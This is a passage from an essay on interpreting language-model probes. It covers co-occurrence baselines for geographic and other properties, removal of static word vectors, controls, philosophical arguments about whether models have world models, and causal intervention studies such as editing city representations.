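Llama-2-70B achieved 58% of the possible improvement over a baseline built from surface features of each item's text for historical figures, and 54% for headlines. Llama-2-7B achieved 46% and 21%. Together with the published R² values, these shares imply baselines of about 0.61 for the figures and 0.45 for the headlines. The 7B model's R² of 0.56 for headlines is therefore only about 0.12 above the baseline.

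You can also reverse a probe and predict the activations from features. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) do this with several sets of features at once, including fastText vectors and grammatical labels. They then leave out one set at a time and measure how much less of the activations' variance the remaining sets explain. For places, the features could be static vectors, country labels and coordinates. If leaving out the coordinates made predictions worse on unseen places, the activations would contain some geographic structure that the other two sets miss. As Shen and colleagues note, this still doesn't show whether the model uses that structure.

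### Removing the static vectors

Another approach is to remove everything the static vectors can predict from the activations and probe what is left. Barenholtz used ridge regression to learn a matrix *B* that predicts activations from static vectors, then split the activations into two parts:

$$A = SB + (A - SB)$$

The first part is a transformation of the static vectors, so a linear probe can't extract anything from it that it couldn't extract from those vectors. The second part, the residual, is the rest of the activations. The regression uses only training items and never uses the coordinates.

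A probe on Llama-2-7B's residual predicted places with an R² between 0.27 and 0.39, down from 0.88. Interpreting this drop requires two comparisons. Removing any large part of the activations might have lowered the score, so Barenholtz also removed random directions that accounted for the same share of the variance. The regression itself might also have lowered it, so he repeated the regression with each static vector assigned to the wrong place. Neither changed the score much. The drop therefore depends on information that the static vectors and the activations share about the same places.

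This still doesn't show whether they share a map or only country labels, because R² falls in both cases. As in the invented example of Astria, Belmora and Cordia, a weighted sum of country labels can reproduce any map that is accurate only to the level of countries. If the static vectors contain the labels, a linear regression can predict such a map and remove it. If the vectors contain the map, the regression will remove the part of the labels that lines up with latitude.

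Removing country labels first makes the test more informative, because any remaining overlap must involve differences within countries. The static vectors share some of this finer structure with Llama-2, but labels for states and provinces could also produce that overlap.

It is also tempting to treat the residual's R² as the part of the model's knowledge that goes beyond word associations. A simple case shows why this is wrong. Suppose an activation is a single number *y*, which comes entirely from word associations and equals the property exactly. The static vector is a noisier version of the same number, *s* = *y* + *e*, where *y* and *e* are independent and have the same variance. The best prediction of *y* from *s* is *s*/2, which leaves

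$$y - \tfrac{s}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - e)$$

This residual still predicts *y* with an R² of 0.5, even though the activation contained only word associations, because the static vector was too noisy to remove them completely. Static vectors trained on more text or tied to the right entities would remove more.

### When a baseline fails for the wrong reason

A baseline may fail because of a small sample or a badly fitted probe rather than missing information. In the first version of his paper, Barenholtz tested seven properties of 100 cities, with about 80 for training and 20 for testing. The probe recovered latitude, longitude and temperature, but its R² for GDP per capita was −2.6 with GloVe and −1.0 with word2vec, and its R² for population was even lower. Barenholtz presented GDP per capita and population as negative controls, meaning properties that the probe should fail to predict if it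 only picks up what the text reflects.

Yet in 2015 Gupta and colleagues had already predicted countries' GDP per capita from word2vec vectors, with less than half the error of guessing the mean. The two studies used different places and different vectors, but text clearly contains some information about wealth.

The score of −2.6 shows that something went wrong with the fit, because always guessing the mean would score about 0. A constant guess would have to be 1.6 standard deviations away from the mean to score that low. Overfitting is one possible cause, since the model had 300 numbers per city and only 80 cities to learn from.

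Another is a missing intercept, the constant that a probe adds to all its predictions. Without it, a penalty on large weights pulls predictions toward zero instead of toward the mean. This would do little harm to predictions of latitude, but the logarithms of GDP and population are far from zero in every city. The formula in the first version includes an intercept, but the latest version specifies that one was fitted for all of its results, which suggests some earlier results may have lacked one.

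Such a failure can make a language model look better than it is. If someone later recovered GDP per capita from a model's activations, the negative baseline score would suggest that the model had learned far more than word associations.

A negative control therefore needs a positive control of the same size. For example, a researcher could repeatedly draw 100 random places from the full list and check how often the probe recovers latitude. If it often fails, its failure on GDP means little. Training on increasing amounts of data also helps show whether a larger sample would improve accuracy. In *From Encoding to Generation*, accuracy rose from 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion to 63.2% with 240, but only to 63.6% with 320, so more data would probably add little. The negative control should be a property that we have no reason to expect the surrounding words to reflect, such as the numerical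 ISO codes on which word2vec failed in 2015.

### Setting the property against the wording

Even with a good baseline, a property and the words that usually accompany it will indicate the same answer in most natural examples. Barenholtz suggests testing items where the two conflict. A prompt could describe an invented village in Kenya whose Norwegian founders built a wooden church and named the streets after fjords. Averaging the word vectors would shift the village's predicted location toward Norway, while a model that used the stated location would place it in Kenya.

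Pairs of sentences with the same words are even better. "A ship from Norway sank off Kenya" and "A ship from Kenya sank off Norway" have the same average word vector, so a probe on that average must give both wrecks the same location. The researcher should add the same neutral ending to both sentences and take the activation there, because otherwise the probe could read the last country name. Sentence structure should also vary across pairs, because a system that had learned only that "off" comes before the location would get this pair right.

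Another option is to change the rules that connect words to the property. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) asked language models for the coordinates of objects described with compass directions, first with the usual axes and then with swapped, rotated or randomly rearranged ones. It also asked the models to state the new directions, which helps to distinguish failing to understand the changed rules from failing to apply them.

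### An invented example: the heights of mountains

Suppose researchers train a linear probe to predict height from a language model's activations on the names of 6,000 mountains, get an R² of 0.75, and conclude that the model represents how high mountains are. Heinzerling and Inui made a similar claim when they found directions for birth years and populations.

Word associations could explain much of this score. Himalayan names occur near "expedition" and "oxygen", and names in lower ranges occur near "picnic" and "footpath". A range oracle, which gives every mountain the average height of its range, might do better than the probe, so the main score should be the correlation with height within ranges. But the highest peaks in a range are usually the most famous, so a probe could rank them by fame rather than height. The baseline therefore needs to include how often each name appears in text,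 as well as averaged word vectors, entity vectors and range labels.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers would then use the same mountains, split and type of probe throughout, reduce the activations to 300 numbers, and choose the layer using part of the training set. They would measure how much the activations add to the combined baseline and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole mountain ranges. Latitude could serve as a positive control. The last digit of the height in meters would be a good negative control, because it can't be inferred from a mountain's surroundings or reputation. If a probe on the activations could predict that digit, the model would probably have memorized written heights.

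The second test separates height from wording. Each prompt introduces five new mountains with invented names, here called A to E, in four statements given in random order: A is higher than B, B is higher than C, C is higher than D, and D is higher than E. Half of the prompts give the same order using "lower than". The prompt then ends with a neutral sentence that mentions either B or D. Both names appear twice in the statements, once as the higher mountain and once as the lower one, so counting phrases such as "is higher than B" cannot distinguish them. The researchers apply the probe they trained on real mountains and check whether it predicts a greater height for B than for D.

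They would write down the following criteria before running either test.

| Test | Prediction of the null | Result that would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Real mountains, within ranges | Activations add almost nothing to the combined baseline | The correlation rises by at least 0.10, and the 95% interval excludes 0 |
| Invented mountains, B against D | The probe is right about 50% of the time | The probe is right at least 60% of the time, and at least 10 points more often than any baseline built from the prompt's counts |

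With 400 independent prompts, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, so a score of 60% would be four standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The baselines built from the prompt's counts are necessary because indirect associations might raise the score. For example, B appears with A, which is always the higher mountain.

If the model passed only the first test, that would reject the null for these baselines. The model would have better information about real heights than the baselines do, but that information could have come from memorized figures or from associations learned from more text. If the model passed only the second test, it could work out an order from statements in the prompt, but the original result for real mountains would still have a simpler explanation. Passing both would reject the null hypothesis that fixed associations explain the probe's success.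 The researchers would still have to change the activations along the height direction and check whether the model's answers about which mountain is higher change too.

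## Whether word associations and a world model exclude each other

One argument sums up much of the dispute over probes. If a successful linear probe shows that a system has a world model, then word2vec has one, because a probe can also recover latitude from its vectors. But word2vec is only a table of word associations, so a successful probe doesn't show that a system has a world model. Someone who trusts the probe can instead conclude that word2vec has a world model. The writer Gwern noted this in a comment on jacob_drori's post about a globe in Llama-3, calling it "a modus ponens/tollens thing". Several philosophers think both sides give the probe too much weight, because having a world model depends on how a system uses the information.

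### What a matched score shows

Barenholtz defends the first version of the argument. He claims that we can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether language models have world models, not that they lack them. This follows from the ordinary rule that a result supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. If static word vectors score as well as a language model, that score is about as likely whether or not the language model has a world model. This is hard to dispute, but it covers only the results that static vectors match.

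In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the much stronger claim that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Williams (2025) retells their thought experiment in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two people on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph, and a clever octopus taps the cable. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signal to one.

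Comparing a model with a co-occurrence baseline can't test this claim. The octopus argument could be right about Llama-2 even if Llama-2 far outperformed word2vec, and wrong even if the two tied.

### The world's layout in the statistics

The reply to both is that word associations are not superficial. Karkada and colleagues traced the circle of months to a hidden variable, the season. A system that recovers this variable has learned a feature of the world from text. They write that models trained only on text have developed "a form of perceptual grounding" when they arrange hues as a color wheel. The philosopher Anders Søgaard has answered the octopus argument similarly, by pointing to matches between the arrangement of a model's vectors and the arrangement of things in the world.

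Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence. It exists when we can pair internal states with things in the world so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. For example, cities that are close to each other might have vectors that are close to each other.

The main objection is that correspondences are easy to find. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system. Williams adds that almost any two structures correspond if there is enough freedom in how their parts are paired. The distances between states of a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the match would explain nothing about the frog.

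The hidden season rules out coincidence for the months. It doesn't resolve Williams's more specific worry that a model's states may match the world only because they match the statistics of language, which in turn match the world. This is true of word2vec. Training fits its vectors to a table close to PMI, so they match the table even where it differs from the facts. For example, writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. If so, rearranging the vectors to fit the true capitals would make word2vec worse at predicting words.

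Word2vec has therefore recovered part of the world's layout, but its training does not reward it for getting that layout right where the text is wrong. Whether to call this a representation of the world is partly a choice of words, but experiments can investigate whether a language model goes further.

### Information, use and error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding turns three widely accepted conditions for representation into tests for neural networks. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

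A successful probe is enough to meet the first condition, so static vectors meet it too. To test the second, Harding proposes changing an activation so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged. If the system then does worse at its task, it was using the information. Changing only that property is hard, because the activation for "Oslo" also carries information about climate, language and country.

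The third condition is meant to explain failures. If a model places Nauru in the Indian Ocean and then names the wrong neighbors, the misplaced position explains the mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether this condition is necessary. *Representation in large language models* drops it and objects to tying representation to a particular task, because the resulting claims are less general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three conditions to a network that compares inputs. If the network treats two different inputs as the same, it is natural to say that it misrepresents them and that this helps explain its wrong answer.

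Word2vec does surprisingly well by these standards. It is trained to predict neighboring words, and it would presumably do worse at predicting "organising" or "anaheim" if someone deleted the directions that encode longitude. So it seems to use information about longitude, at least for that task.

Williams's account is stricter. It requires a system's success to depend on how well its internal structure matches the world, so it matters what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. "Warsaw" would still be the best prediction of the next word, but the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital. Williams argues that a model trained only to predict text has the task of predicting the next word, while human feedback on helpfulness and honesty can give a model the task of answering correctly.

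He proposes an experiment to test which structure a model relies on. Researchers would adjust the arrangement of its activations toward the facts and, separately, toward the word statistics, then compare how much each change helps. The experiment requires cases where the facts and the word statistics differ, as they may for Australia and Sydney.

A structure that comes from co-occurrence can still be useful for computing. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same mechanism in layer 18 to answer "What is 7 + 9?", "What is two days after Friday?" and similar questions about months. Word statistics can explain why the model represents months in a circle, but not why it can do addition with them.

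### Space and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's, and found some that track location or date across several kinds of places or works. No one had trained these neurons on coordinates, so Gurnee and Tegmark took them as very strong evidence that the model uses features for location and date.

The researchers changed the decade the model gave by holding a time neuron at a fixed value, and they did the same to nine other neurons in the same layer for comparison. For location, they only switched neurons off. They set one of two space neurons to zero while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten places in the text where its predictions worsened most.

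For the first neuron, all ten were about climate, and in seven the missing token was a code such as "Aw" (tropical savanna climate). The largest increase in loss was 2.1, so the probability of the right token fell to about an eighth of its normal value. For the second neuron, the missing word was "Europe" in five of the ten cases, including a sentence that described Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

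These neurons clearly affect the output, but the effects are what we would expect from word associations. A neuron that responded to tropical vocabulary would help predict tropical climate codes, whether or not the model had a map. Lists of the ten worst cases also don't show how much the neurons matter on average.

### Moving Tokyo toward Buenos Aires

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited positions directly. They trained probes to predict coordinates from the activations of two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then changed a city's activation *h* step by step to reduce the probe's error *L*:

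$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

Reversing the sign moves the activation away from the true location.

In the first test, a separate classifier predicted a city's country from the model's last layer. Edits toward the city's true location raised the classifier's accuracy, edits away from that location lowered it, and random noise made no difference. When Chen and colleagues edited Tokyo toward the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but the shifts were too small to change the predicted country.

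In the second test, GPT-Neo completed sentences of the form "X is located in the country of". Its accuracy rose by only 0.0018 after 80 editing steps toward the true location, but fell almost to zero after 80 steps away. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its best, so better coordinates had little room to improve it. But editing toward the true location stops when the probe's error reaches zero, while editing away from it can continue indefinitely, and with squared error each step away makes the next one larger. The steps away may therefore have pushed the activation far outside the range the model normally produces, where almost any edit of that size would ruin the answer. Chen and colleagues report no random edit of the same size for this test.

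Williams objects that the study scored both models against the true country, although the models had learned only to predict text. The study also didn't test edits toward the word statistics.

A further problem is that country labels alone could produce the same effects. Take the invented countries again, with Astria at 10°, Belmora at 30° and Cordia at 50°. A probe with a constant term can predict their latitudes as

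$$\hat y = 30 - 20x_A + 20x_C$$

An Astrian town has the labels $(x_A, x_B, x_C) = (1, 0, 0)$. The smallest edit that raises its predicted latitude from 10° to 50° changes these to (0, 0, 1), the labels of a town in Cordia. The model will then give Cordia as the town's country, although it has no map and the researcher targeted only the predicted latitude.

Stopping halfway is more revealing. Raising the prediction to 30° gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is half Astria and half Cordia, with no Belmora component. A model with a real latitude axis should answer "Belmora". That answer would still rule out only separate labels, because overlapping associations with neighboring countries could also favor the one in the middle.

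### A globe or an atlas

After finding that he could read an atlas from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, jacob_drori asked whether the model also uses a globe, which would be more useful for working out distances. He took Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places, removed about 7,000 whose country the model got wrong, and trained a linear probe to predict three coordinates instead of two. On held-out places, the probe's average error was 535 miles, measured in a straight line through the Earth.

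The result doesn't settle his question, because he did not intervene on the model. A probe could also build either shape from country labels, by assigning each country its average position in two or three coordinates, depending on the shape. Keeping only places whose country the model correctly identifies makes this especially easy.

Chen and colleagues came closer to a causal comparison. They trained some probes on errors in latitude and longitude and others on distances over the Earth's surface. With DeBERTa, edits based on the second kind raised the country classifier's accuracy by 0.025 more than edits based on the first. With GPT-Neo, the two kinds gave similar gains. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models encode some of the Earth's real geometry, but the difference could also arise because one loss function trains better probes.

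A globe and a flat map differ most in the Pacific. Fiji and Samoa are neighbors on a globe but lie at opposite edges of a standard atlas map. If shifting the model's representation of Fiji slightly east made the model give a shorter distance to Samoa, that would be evidence that it represents a globe rather than a flat map.

### An edit that only a position explains

Steering alone doesn't refute the co-occurrence null, because a direction built from word associations can also change a model's output, as the pain and emotion experiments may illustrate. An edit counts against the null only if its effects follow from the new position and not from the new associations.

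Distances are a good candidate. Researchers could move Oslo 10° east in a model's activations, which would put it among small islands in the Baltic Sea, and then ask the model how far Oslo is from three cities.

| City | Distance from Oslo | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Bergen | 305 km | about 850 km |
| Stockholm | 417 km | about 160 km |
| Helsinki | 790 km | about 230 km |

The 10° shift alone determines all three changes. Making Oslo "more Finnish" might bring it closer to Helsinki, but there is no reason it would produce these particular distances. The edit should move Oslo to a place with no city, because otherwise it might just replace Oslo's associations with another city's. The researchers should also repeat the edit using a direction that static vectors can predict. If that direction works equally well, the effect requires nothing beyond fixed associations.

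No published test on real places goes this far, but related work supplies some of the methods. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) edited a model's vectors to set how strongly a verb favors one sentence structure, a graded property, to chosen values. The model's preferences shifted accordingly. The same vectors also contained error signals, which the model did not use when producing sentences. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the vector for an intersection into the taxi model trained on random walks, gave the model a legal move, and checked which intersection's vector grew most afterward. They could draw the map of Manhattan from the results. This tests a consequence of being at a particular place, as the distances to Oslo would.

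### Causal tests in language models since 2025

Several recent studies intervene on spatial relations that a prompt describes. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identified three directions in a model's activations that seemed to encode the positions of objects. Pushing the activations along these directions changed the model's answer about where an object was in 74.3% of cases, including all 200 cases of "above" and "below". But the answer was a direction word, so the push may have raised the probability of "above" without changing the object's represented position. Asking about a consequence, such as which object a falling ball would hit first, would help to show whether the push changed the represented position or only the probability of a word.

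*Context Is King* (2026) replaced the activation of the item in a question with that of another item from the same prompt. The answers changed to match the new item, but did so cleanly only in the larger models, such as Gemma-12B and Qwen-27B. The paper acknowledges that this shows the model uses the item's identity but doesn't show which geometric direction carries it. Similarly, replacing Oslo's whole activation with Helsinki's could change every distance correctly even if the model had memorized a separate table of distances for each city.

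*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found weaker spatial information, with probes reaching an R² of at most about 0.40. Replacing middle-layer activations moved answers toward the altered positions, but the paper describes the representations as fragmented and only weakly connected to the model's decisions.

Whether a network forms a world model seems to depend heavily on how it was trained. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner and Burgess (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 on routes through grids. The version trained on random walks stopped relying on the earlier direction tokens by its middle layers, which suggests that it had combined them into a position. Versions trained to reach goals efficiently kept relying on those tokens in every layer. The taxi models showed a similar contrast between random walks and shortest paths.

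*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about whether language models use coordinates. Models with more than about ten billion parameters inferred relationships that the prompt hadn't stated, even between items with invented names, so fixed word associations cannot explain the result. But the models mostly stored the relationships as links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, instead of placing every item in a shared coordinate system. Changing the stored links gave the models "false memories", which altered their answers in predictable ways. A model can therefore learn and use relationships that go beyond word associations without having anything like a map with axes.
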